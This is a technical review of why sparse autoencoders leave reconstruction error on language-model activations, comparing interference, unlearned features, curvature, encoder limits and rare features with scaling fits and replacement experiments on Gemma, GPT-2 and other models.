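A linear formula can predict a squared length if the residual is a sum of unlearned features. Suppose these features have perpendicular unit directions $w_i$, that feature $i$ always has the same strength $s_i$ when active, and that the rest of the activation is perpendicular to them. Take the vector $a = \sum_i s_i w_i$. Each active feature then adds $s_i^2$ to the inner product $a \cdot x$ and the same $s_i^2$ to the squared length of the residual, so the prediction is exact. It gets worse when strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution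 with mean 1, the correlation between the prediction and the squared length is 0.90. (Engels and colleagues print 0.73, but their own formula evaluates to 0.90.)

Engels and colleagues conclude that residuals consist largely of unlearned features. But a residual made entirely of interference could pass the same test. If every pair of active features adds an interference term of equal size, and these terms are perpendicular to each other, the squared length of the interference is proportional to the number of active pairs, $k(k-1)/2$. When $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20, a linear function of $k$ explains 98 percent of the variance in the number of pairs. A linear probe that can count the active features can therefore predict how much interference they cause. A linear probe may well be able to count them, since Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of the whole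 activation almost perfectly.

The second regression predicted the residual vector itself, using a matrix $B$ chosen to make $Bx$ as close as possible to $x - \hat{x}$. Its $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active latents. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations. If $B$ corrected only for this, the cosine similarity between $Bx$ and $x$ would be near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, so $B$ was doing more than correcting length.

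The matrix can do this because its input is the whole activation, including the part the dictionary missed. If the missed part lies in dimensions that the rest of the activation doesn't use, projecting onto those dimensions recovers it perfectly. Engels and colleagues infer that autoencoders fail to learn large linear subspaces of the activations.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression divides every residual into a linear error $Bx$ and a nonlinear error $x - \hat{x} - Bx$. The share of the activation's variance in the second part is the nonlinear FVU:

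$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x} - Bx\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. The total error fell only because the linear part shrank. On individual tokens, the linear error also shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error hardly changed. Raising L0, however, reduced the nonlinear error.

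The finding that nonlinear error stays constant as width grows comes from these two middle layers, which have the most published dictionaries. At four other layers (5 and 19 of the smaller model, 9 and 31 of the larger), the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

To see whether linear and nonlinear error differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The errors came from a Gemma 2 9B sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents, for which the two parts were of similar size. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. They then had Llama 3.1 70B predict when each of 1,000 latents would be active, given a short written explanation of the latent. Its predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for latents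 from the linear error. In a separate test, the squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error.

All three results suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but the differences are modest, and some difference follows from the definitions. The linear error is a linear map of the activation, so any sparse features in $x$ are also sparse features of $Bx$, with new directions. A five-point gap is small given this advantage. The nonlinear error also has some structure, since a sparse dictionary explained 41 percent of its variance, compared with a limit of about 25 percent on pure noise for 16,000 latents with 60 active.

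Larger dictionaries also mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's error on each token by multiplying a smaller dictionary's squared error by a fixed number. The predictions were good and worsened only gradually as the difference in size grew. Adding the size of the nonlinear error as a predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to a further 5 percent.

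That pattern would fit interference, which should be strongest on tokens with many active features. But an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents would also cover those tokens least well, even without interference. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction gets harder later in a passage, and suggest that later activations contain more features. Either interference or the fixed number of latents could explain this result too.

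### A model of the error and its test

Engels and colleagues explain these results with their division of the residual into unlearned features, a dense component and introduced error. They assume that the error an autoencoder introduces is nonlinear in $x$, because the encoder is nonlinear. Unlearned features and the dense component are parts of $x$, and if they lie in dimensions of their own, a linear map can recover them. This gives each part of the measurement a meaning:

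- The linear error that disappears as the dictionary grows consists of unlearned features.
- The linear error that would remain at any width is the dense component.
- The nonlinear error is introduced error.

To test this reading, they needed activations with known contents, so they used reconstructions from a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 68. Each reconstruction is an exact sparse sum of known directions. They passed these reconstructions through the autoencoder again, masking some of its latents to simulate unlearned features, adding Gaussian noise to the input to simulate a dense component, and adding noise to the output to simulate error introduced by the autoencoder.

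The estimates tracked the amounts of noise that had been added. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. The cross-correlations were low, at 0.14 between input noise and estimated introduced error and 0.10 between output noise and the estimated dense component. Engels and colleagues interpret the 0.14 correlation as a sign that some of the dense component may leak into the nonlinear error.

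A high correlation shows that an estimate rises and falls with the true amount, but not that the two are equal. If the method always found a third of the dense component and assigned the rest to introduced error, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true amount.

The method failed on a second set of artificial data. Engels and colleagues drew 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, summed about 100 at a time to make activations, and left out some directions to imitate an incomplete dictionary. They added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many directions were missing. Instead, it followed a parabola as they removed more directions, rising to a peak in the middle and then falling.

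A short calculation reproduces this shape. Suppose the missing features hold a share $q$ of the variance, and are spread over the dimensions in the same way as everything else. No direction then distinguishes missing features from learned ones. The best a linear map can do is to return $q$ times the activation, which leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = q(1 - q)$$

This is zero when none or all of the variance is missing, and reaches a quarter when half is missing. Unlearned linear features can therefore appear as nonlinear error if they overlap enough with learned ones.

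Real activations seem to be better separated than complete mixing would imply. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total FVU falls from about 0.31 to 0.22 as the dictionary grows from 16,000 latents to a million. Complete mixing would give a nonlinear error of 0.21 for the smaller dictionary and 0.17 for the larger one, but the measured value stays near 0.12. Partial mixing may help explain why the nonlinear error does fall with width at four other layers.

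### Where interference would appear

Interference from earlier layers is already part of the activation's dense component when the autoencoder receives it. In the model of Engels and colleagues, it should therefore appear mainly in the linear error that remains as autoencoders get larger, with little in the nonlinear error.

Interference comes from nonlinear computation, but it can still count as linear error, because "nonlinear error" means only that a linear map of the finished activation cannot predict the error. For example, the shared neuron described earlier computes $\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - \tfrac12)$ for two features that are each 0 or 1, and adds an unwanted $\tfrac12$ when both are on. If the neuron's output and both features can be read separately from the activation, subtracting half of each feature from the output leaves exactly the unwanted term. The regression would class this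 term as linear error, even though a ReLU produced it.

The encoder's threshold can also make an error nonlinear, even without any nonlinear computation in the model. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 0.8 and 1.2, and its latent has a threshold of 1. The autoencoder reconstructs 0 and 1.2 correctly but reconstructs 0.8 as 0. The residual along the feature's direction is then 0, 0.8 and 0, which is not a linear function of the feature.

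The placement of interference assumes that it lies mostly in dimensions the features don't use. If interference held 6 percent of the variance and had the same spread as the features, the formula above would leave 94 percent of it in the nonlinear error. It could have that spread if a network writes it along the directions of existing features, for example as a small wrong value on each inactive feature. If interference goes mostly into directions where the features have little variance, a linear map recovers more of it. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

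Engels and colleagues also tested how well earlier parts of the network predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Reconstructions of the preceding sublayers' outputs and of the previous activation linearly predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the whole residual. A linear prediction would capture only part of any interference, because interference depends on combinations of earlier features. Unlearned features can also have earlier causes. The layer's own reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear error, but this figure is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error contains the reconstruction by definition.

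### How much room there is for interference

The fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B turns these considerations into numbers. Engels and colleagues used seven dictionaries, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, each with an L0 as close to 60 as the collection allowed. For $W$ latents they found

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}$$

and a nonlinear FVU of 0.122 at every width. The floor of 0.186 is higher than the nonlinear error, so $0.186 - 0.122 = 0.064$ is linear error that the fit predicts would remain in any larger dictionary.

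| | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Fitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error that shrinks with width | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Persistent linear error | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total FVU | 0.311 | 0.251 | 0.219 | 0.186 |
| Persistent linear error, share of total | 21% | 26% | 29% | 34% |
| Whole floor, share of total | 60% | 74% | 85% | 100% |

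If interference behaves as the model of Engels and colleagues implies, it can account for at most the persistent linear error, about 0.06 of the activation's variance. If it can also appear as nonlinear error, the limit rises to all of the persistent error, about 0.19 of the variance. For the dictionary with 16,000 latents, persistent interference could therefore account for at most 21 percent of the residual in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

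Both figures are upper bounds on the error from interference, because they include every other cause of persistent error. The persistent linear error could come from other dense or curved structure, and the nonlinear error could come entirely from the encoder, so the true share of interference could be close to zero. The bounds also apply only to interference that wider dictionaries cannot learn. Interference from frequent interactions between a few features could be part of the 0.125 that shrinks with width.

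The sizes of these residuals are consistent with interference. In the earlier example with small random errors on 10,000 inactive features, after the dictionary had absorbed about a fifth of the errors, a standard deviation of 0.013 would leave an FVU of 0.064, and 0.025 would leave 0.186. Errors between 1 and 3 percent of an active feature's size would therefore be enough to reach either ceiling.

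The persistent linear error is the less certain of the two because it is a small difference between an extrapolated floor and a separate measurement. A curve of the same form through the fitted values at 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 latents has a floor of 0.186. Lowering only the last value from 0.219 to 0.209 moves the floor to about 0.12, and the persistent linear error disappears. A fit to all seven dictionaries would probably be less sensitive to one point, but an error of this size could also affect several of the larger dictionaries at once.

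*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries received relatively little training. Those with up to 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million on 16 billion. Gao and colleagues had found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs grows with the number of latents $n$, roughly as $n^{0.65}$. By that rule, the largest dictionaries needed about 60 billion tokens, roughly four times what they received. Undertraining raises their error, which flattens the curve and can make the floor look higher than it is.

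### Later measurements

Zaher and colleagues repeated the scaling analysis with all 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths for a given L0, which is too few to estimate a floor. The fits gave nonzero floors at all six layers with more widths. At five of these layers, a power law plus a constant fitted better than three alternative formulas, after adjusting for the number of parameters.

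These floors vary greatly between layers. At three layers of the smaller model, the fitted exponents imply that the floor is about a third to two thirds of the error at 16,000 latents. At layer 20 of the larger model, the floor is 60 percent of the error, near the top of this range, although the error measures differ slightly. Zaher and colleagues found higher floors at layers where the activations form more curved sets, and proposed curvature as a cause.

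Both analyses use the same autoencoders, so the second does not remove the doubt about training. It adds to that doubt because Zaher and colleagues had to discard 19 of 212 data points, most of them from the two largest widths. They discarded points because a wider dictionary had a higher error than a narrower one, or because the points were otherwise inconsistent with the fitted law.

One paper has partly replicated the split of autoencoder error into linear and nonlinear parts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained new JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope autoencoders at a similar L0. They also left less linear error, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear.

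This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of unlearned features. A dictionary that covers only medicine can use its latents for rarer medical concepts, which reduces the linear error. Interference that the model itself produces should be harder to remove by retraining the autoencoder. However, exam questions are a narrow kind of text and may produce fewer combinations of features, which would reduce interference or make it easier to learn. For Gemma 2 9B, O'Neill and colleagues also raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as the dictionaries grew, so their results cannot show how much linear error would remain as width increased at a fixed sparsity.

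Other models have residuals of similar size when the measurement excludes a single direction that can hold almost all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with this direction excluded, standard autoencoders with 64 active latents left 12 to 33 percent of the variance unexplained, with the highest figure for Qwen-2.5-7B. These measurements do not separate linear from nonlinear error or estimate a floor for the error.

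Llama 3.1 8B, the only model outside the Gemma family in the study by Engels and colleagues, had dictionaries of only two widths per layer. No published work seems to have measured the linear and nonlinear errors across many widths in a newer model, or with dictionaries that were all trained enough. The ceilings of 0.06 and 0.19 therefore come from one layer of one model from 2024. Fully trained dictionaries for that layer would be enough to check them. If the fitted floor fell to about 0.12, the model of Engels and colleagues would allow almost no interference that survives scaling.

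## Other explanations for error that persists in large dictionaries

Even if the error in fully trained dictionaries does level off near 0.19 of the variance, interference may not be the cause. The network's features may be curved, the encoder may activate the wrong latents, the limit on active latents may be too low, or the missing features may be extremely rare. Published error figures can also differ by a factor of hundreds depending on how researchers measured them.

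### Curved features

Curvature in a feature requires extra latents, either in the dictionary or active on each token, but it sets no lower limit on the error. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle, as the days of the week do in some models. If only one latent may be active, ten evenly spaced directions leave about 3 percent of the squared length unexplained, and a hundred leave 0.03 percent. If two may be active, the three directions of the triangle example reconstruct every point on the circle exactly.

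A curved surface of many dimensions can still require a very large dictionary. If a dictionary covers a surface of $D$ dimensions with $n$ flat patches, the width of each patch shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$. The distance between a flat patch and the curved surface is proportional to the square of the patch's width, so the squared error falls as $n^{-4/D}$. Doubling the dictionary therefore divides the squared error by 16 for a curve, but reduces it by only 13 percent for a surface of 20 dimensions.

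Zaher and colleagues tested their curvature explanation on 150 artificial surfaces of 4 to 16 dimensions, using TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and up to 4,096 latents in total. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9 percent. Curvature explained 51 percent of the variation in the error left at 4,096 latents, and the number of dimensions explained 23 percent. Similarly, in the patch calculation, the number of dimensions sets the exponent and curvature multiplies the error at every width. A large error at 4,096 latents therefore does not prove that the error has a floor, and Zaher and colleagues do not treat it as proof.

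The evidence from real activations is weaker. At three layers in each of two Gemma models, the fitted floors rank in the same order as the layers' curvature and dimension. The rankings would match by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both.

The curvature measure may also respond to noise. It fits a flat patch to an activation's 30 nearest neighbors and another to its 200 nearest, then takes the increase in the share of variance left unexplained. But a flat patch fits 30 scattered points better than 200 even when nothing is curved. With a ten-dimensional patch, pure high-dimensional noise would score about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A layer with a lot of noise-like interference could therefore appear more curved and also have a higher error floor.

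Dictionaries do break up curved features in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* first tested autoencoders on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, which it calls manifolds. With very few active latents, the autoencoders scattered each shape over unrelated groups of latents. With about four, a small fixed group covered the whole shape, and with more, many redundant latents shared it. In Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoders of five designs showed this last pattern, which the paper calls dilution. Covering curves such as those for temperature or years took many more latents than the curves have dimensions. Much of this work took place at Goodfire, whose summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives an example in which one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

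Dilution makes latents harder to interpret, but it does not necessarily leave a large residual. The study analyzed only autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

A few latents can be enough to approximate a curve closely. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 percent of their variance. Ten latents, with two or three active at a time, reproduce the curve closely, apart from slight kinks.

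Gurnee and colleagues worked with averages, which remove any error that varies between tokens, so the residual on a single token could be much larger. The limit on active latents also matters. If a token had 20 curved features and each needed three latents, they would use up a limit of 60 and leave none for other features.

Curvature and interference also partly overlap. The interaction between two graded features can change direction as one of them grows, so the activation follows a bent path. A geometric measurement would register the bend as curvature even if the interaction serves no purpose.

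### Encoders that misjudge overlapping latents

A standard encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, which is often too little information to set the latent correctly when directions overlap. Suppose latents A and B have directions with an inner product of 0.6. The reading along A is 0.6 either when only A is active, at 0.6, or when only B is active, at 1. The reading along B would distinguish the two cases, but the encoder does not use it to set A. The encoder could read A along a direction perpendicular to B, but a dictionary with more latents than dimensions cannot do this for every overlapping pair.

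*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves a general limit for Boolean features with Gaussian noise. If a latent's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum always gives the correct probability that the latent is active. Iterative methods avoid this limit because they estimate the latents together, so evidence for one latent can lower the estimate of another.

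According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimization needs a nearly linear number. For 60 active features, the quadratic requirement is about 3,600 dimensions, ignoring constants, or roughly the width of Gemma 2 9B.

A weak encoder can also make an error curve level off. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits with ten active latents per image. As the dictionary grew, the error of four standard designs stopped improving, while that of a matching-pursuit autoencoder continued to improve. The data were raw pixels, which contain no interference from a network, so the plateau must have come from the autoencoders. The result may not hold for language-model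 activations, which are very different from small images.

The closest test on a language model suggests that the encoder causes little of the error. Engels and colleagues took the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, kept their directions fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a stepwise search. Each token kept the same number of active latents. The total FVU fell by only 3 to 5 percent, for example from 0.311 to about 0.30, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. A similar search had removed 28 to 44 percent of the squared error in the small expander dictionaries described earlier.

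This result fits poorly with the three-part error model, which treats nonlinear error as the autoencoder's mistake. If the encoder were choosing the wrong latents, a better search should have reduced that error. The mistake could instead be in the learned directions, or the nonlinear error could include more than the autoencoder's mistakes, such as unlearned features that overlap with learned ones, or interference. Gradient pursuit is also only an approximate search, and it used directions that training had fitted to the original encoder.

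Later work supports the suspicion about directions. In controlled experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) found that iterative inference on an autoencoder's existing dictionary did not close the gap in recovering the true features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* cites this result and therefore changes both inference and learning. On Gemma 2 2B, its method got better at detecting concepts as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while standard designs largely leveled off. Better concept detection does not imply lower reconstruction error, and the paper describes earlier results of iterative inference on language models as mixed.

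Encoder errors resemble interference because both come from overlapping directions and get worse when more features are active. But encoder errors arise in the dictionary, so a better dictionary can remove them, while interference that the network has computed is part of the activation.

### Shrinkage, dead latents and the choice of L0

Shrinkage means that an autoencoder picks the right latents but makes their values too small. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations. If a reconstruction had exactly the right direction and were 10 percent too short, the residual would contain only 1 percent of the activation's squared length. The shorter length also does not show that the latent values are too small. Any reconstruction that leaves 19 percent of the squared length in a residual perpendicular to it is 10 percent shorter than the activation, because $\sqrt{0.81}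 = 0.9$.

Dead latents, which almost never activate, make a dictionary smaller than its nominal size. If only about a third of the latents in the widest Gemma Scope dictionary were live, as in the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, the part of its error that shrinks with width would be about 1.4 times as large as with all latents live. The increase would be roughly 0.01 of the variance. Even a change that small at the widest dictionary is enough to move the fitted floor from 0.19 to about 0.12.

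A low L0 can set a minimum error that remains however large the dictionary is. Suppose tokens have 75 active features on average, all of equal strength and with perpendicular directions, and the dictionary can use only 60 latents per token. If each latent stands for one feature, even a perfect dictionary of unlimited size misses about 20 percent of the variance. If strengths vary, the dictionary can drop the weakest features and lose much less. With exponentially distributed strengths, a limit of 60 latents would leave 19 percent of the variance unexplained only if tokens had about 270 active features.

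If a shortage of active latents caused the error floor, the floor should also fall steeply as their number grows. In the example with 270 features, raising the number from 32 to 128 would lower the floor from 0.36 to 0.04. In the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, the floor fell only from 0.20 to 0.18. A simple shortage of active latents therefore cannot explain most of the GPT-4 floor, though other models may differ.

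A fixed number of active latents can also suit some inputs and not others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that TopK autoencoders do badly when concepts occupy different numbers of dimensions, because every input gets the same number of latents. JumpReLU autoencoders can vary the number, but each latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary, so they can miss concepts that no such boundary separates from the rest. The paper concludes that no single design suits every kind of concept.

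### A long tail of rare features

Error can also persist in a large dictionary because the dictionary is still far too small. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models the activation as a sum of features whose frequencies follow a power law, with the $i$-th most common feature active on a share of tokens proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In this model, a dictionary of $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features, and the error from the rest falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This error approaches zero as $N$ grows, but very slowly if $\alpha$ is small.

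A slow decline of this kind can pass for a constant. The fitted curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is a floor of 0.186 plus a term that falls as $W^{-0.317}$, where $W$ is the number of latents. The following curve has no floor at all:

$$0.252\left(\frac{W}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.04} + 0.059\left(\frac{W}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.55}$$

The two curves differ by at most about 0.001 between 16,384 latents and a million, and by 0.005 at 8 million. At a billion, the curve with the fitted floor gives 0.190 and the alternative gives 0.162. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, an exponent of 0.04 corresponds to frequencies proportional to $i^{-1.04}$, which is close to Zipf's law, the pattern of word frequencies in ordinary text.

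The curve can also flatten and then drop again. Suppose a tenth of the variance comes from a billion equally common features, each active on one token in 100 million. About ten of these features are active on a typical token. A dictionary with a million latents can learn at most a thousandth of the billion features, so the error would stay near 0.10 until the dictionary had hundreds of millions of latents. Even the 16 billion training tokens of the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries would contain each feature only about 160 times. Rare features are also slow to learn under ordinary training because the directions of their latents get fewer useful updates.

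Curved features could make this worse by taking latents away from rare features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary that divides its latents between one very common curved feature and many rarer simple ones. If extra latents on the curve keep reducing the error, the total error is lowest when nearly all of them go there. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. But when the features in their toy data varied in strength as well as position, the autoencoders stopped adding latents to the curve early. It is still unclear whether real dictionaries have this problem.

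### Massive activations and the size of the error

Some published FVUs are not comparable, because a single direction can dominate the variance. Many transformers produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of ten language models, found that they can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance into the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Autoencoders reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

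$$\text{FVU outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

The study's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance, an FVU of 0.0004. They left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, a fraction about 890 times as large. These dictionaries had only 14,336 latents and were trained on 5 million activations, so the 33 percent is not an estimate of the error that would remain with larger dictionaries and more training data.

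The problem also affects some published dictionaries. The typical ratio between the two FVUs is about 99 for the Qwen Scope dictionaries and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Removing activations with extreme lengths, as Qwen Scope's training did, lowers the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03. For the original Gemma Scope, the typical ratio is at most 1.05, so the correction would raise the floor of 0.186 to no more than about 0.195. This hardly changes the estimate of how much of the error at that layer could come from interference.

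Massive activations can also cause some of the error. On the tokens where they occur, standard autoencoders for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for features aligned with the dominant direction. Removing this direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error in the remaining variance by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, to about 22 percent. In the other models the error fell by less than 5 percent, so most of it must have other causes.

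### Where the predictions differ

Interference depends on which features are active together, so its contribution to the residual should change when an unrelated feature becomes active on the same token and nearly vanish when few features are active. The other explanations can account for a similar total error, but under them the residual should depend on different factors.

| Explanation | Shared with interference | Different from interference |
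|---|---|---|
| Curved features | Error can fall slowly with width, and more active latents reduce it | The missing part depends on the value of one concept, whatever else is active |
| Encoder misjudgment | Error grows with overlap and with the number of active features | Better inference or better directions remove it |
| L0 set too low | Error is highest on tokens with many active features | Error falls steeply as L0 rises, without any new directions |
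| Dead or undertrained latents | The error curve flattens at large widths | More training lowers the error at the same width and L0 |
| Rare features | Error looks constant over a limited range of widths | The same missing direction recurs alongside different features, and training on text where it is common lets a dictionary learn it |
| Massive activations | Tokens with unusual activations can have high error | Removing one known direction corrects the FVU and frees active latents |

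## What residuals do inside the model: replacement experiments, transcoders and circuit graphs

The size of a residual does not show whether the network uses what is in it. To test this, researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction partway through a run and let the later layers continue from there. Removing the residual this way should make the model's predictions worse if most of it consists of features, but should have little effect if most of it is interference that later layers tolerate.

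### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ subtracts the residual from the activation. The usual measure of the effect is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused roughly two to four and a half times as much divergence as the random points. The autoencoders seemed to leave out information that was important to the model's output, the opposite of what one would expect if the residual were noise that the model could tolerate.

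But a random point is a weak comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random direction is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, so much of it lies where activations hardly vary and may have little effect on later layers. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the experiment with more realistic changes. One baseline takes the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts and scales it to the length of the residual. Another does the same with artificial activations that have the mean and covariance of real ones. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real ones is a mixture of feature directions, some with a negative sign.

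Most of the gap closed. At layer 6, reconstructions did nearly the same damage as the artificial differences, largely regardless of the autoencoder's L0. The match was looser at other layers, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the effect disappears against a baseline of this kind. Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier baseline, used in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024). That baseline moves an activation toward a different one, which subtracts part of the original, and GPT-2 is unusually sensitive to this subtraction.

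Per unit of length, the residual therefore affects GPT-2 about as much as a random mixture of real features does. This is evidence against the residual being almost entirely harmless noise, but much weaker evidence against noise making up a smaller share of it. Suppose the damage grows with the squared length of the change, and a third of the residual's squared length has no effect on the model. The reconstruction would then do two thirds as much damage as a feature mixture of the same length, and the variation between layers could easily hide a difference of that size.

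Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the residual's direction by various distances. At the same distance, residuals from ordinary autoencoders with a lower L0 changed the model's predictions more. An autoencoder with few active latents probably has to leave out more real features. The residual left when more latents are active could be interference or features with weak effects.

A large residual can be almost harmless, as with the sparsified MLPs in Gemma 3 4B. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation also typically leave large residuals that have little effect on predictions. Shi and colleagues describe one place in a network where the direction along which activations varied most had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the output used two.

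In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the variance a dictionary explains and its effect on the model's predictions in Pythia-1.4B. They predicted each selected layer's activation linearly from an earlier layer and trained the autoencoder only on what the prediction missed. Their dictionaries explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary ones. But when they replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions of the clean activations, the new dictionaries preserved the model's predictions better at every L0. When each replacement also affected the input to the next, the advantage held only at an L0 of 160 or more.

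A small residual also does not make a dictionary better at predicting behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the separate effects of latents predict their joint effect, using six autoencoders at one location in Gemma 3 1B. Across three tasks, the rank correlation between FVU and errors in the sign of the predicted effect was between −0.01 and −0.11. Interference could therefore make up a noticeable share of the variance but have very little effect on the output, in which case a replacement experiment on the whole residual would hardly detect it.

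### Activation plateaus

Adding noise and checking whether the model removes it is a more direct test for noise suppression. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated residual stream activations in GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length constant. They did this just before the second layer, at the last token of ten-token passages. The output barely changed until real activations had been rotated by about 40 degrees, but it began to change immediately for artificial activations with the same mean and covariance. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

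The theory of computation in superposition predicts such plateaus. A random change slightly shifts the readings of thousands of inactive features. If later layers round small readings down to zero, these shifts have no effect until the change is large. Interference from earlier layers would also consist of many small errors, so the same rounding would suppress it.

The theory also predicts that a change concentrated on a few features should affect the model's output sooner than one spread over many. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported support for this prediction, but Heimersheim lost confidence in it after discovering the flaw in their baseline. Better evidence came later from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who estimated feature directions as the difference between average activations on contrasting kinds of text, such as two languages or two verb tenses. In all six models they studied,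 these directions had stronger effects than mixtures of them.

*Finding features in Transformers* (2026) reports a related experiment in which changes along the directions of individual latents had to be much larger than changes along contrastive directions to get a strong response. The same was true of changes in random directions. If the models do protect certain directions from noise, a dictionary's latents may not match those directions closely.

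The plateaus come mainly from MLPs, which is where error correction happens according to the theory. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) studies GPT-2 Large using pairs of sentences that differ only in their last word, gradually moving the activation at that word from one sentence's value to the other's. Each further layer made the plateaus flatter and the transition between them sharper. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalization, an operation that rescales activations.

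*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) notes that the regions of stable output, or plateaus, appear to be much larger than the regions where a network is exactly linear because no neuron crosses its threshold. Many neurons can therefore switch on or off inside a plateau while the output stays nearly the same.

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that none of this requires superposition. A model that works well on ordinary text has to ignore small, irrelevant variations in it, but nothing in training makes the model stable around artificial activations. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment cannot distinguish a network with superposition from one without it, but replied that the insensitivity still needs a mechanism and that some form of error correction remains a likely one.

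Even if the mechanism does handle interference, it need not cancel it. *Activation Plateaus* measures how far an activation $x$ has moved from one endpoint $A$ toward the other endpoint $B$ by

$$d = \frac{\|x - A\|}{\|x - A\| + \|x - B\|}$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are one unit apart and $x$ is a fifth of the way from $A$ to $B$, so that $d = 0.2$. Later layers add a perpendicular difference of three units between the two sentences and process the altered activation exactly as they process $A$. The displacement from $A$ is still 0.2, but $d$ has fallen to about 0.06. The curve flattens because the layers added a larger difference between the sentences but did not respond to the displacement.

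A plateau therefore cannot show whether later layers cancel interference or leave it in the residual stream.

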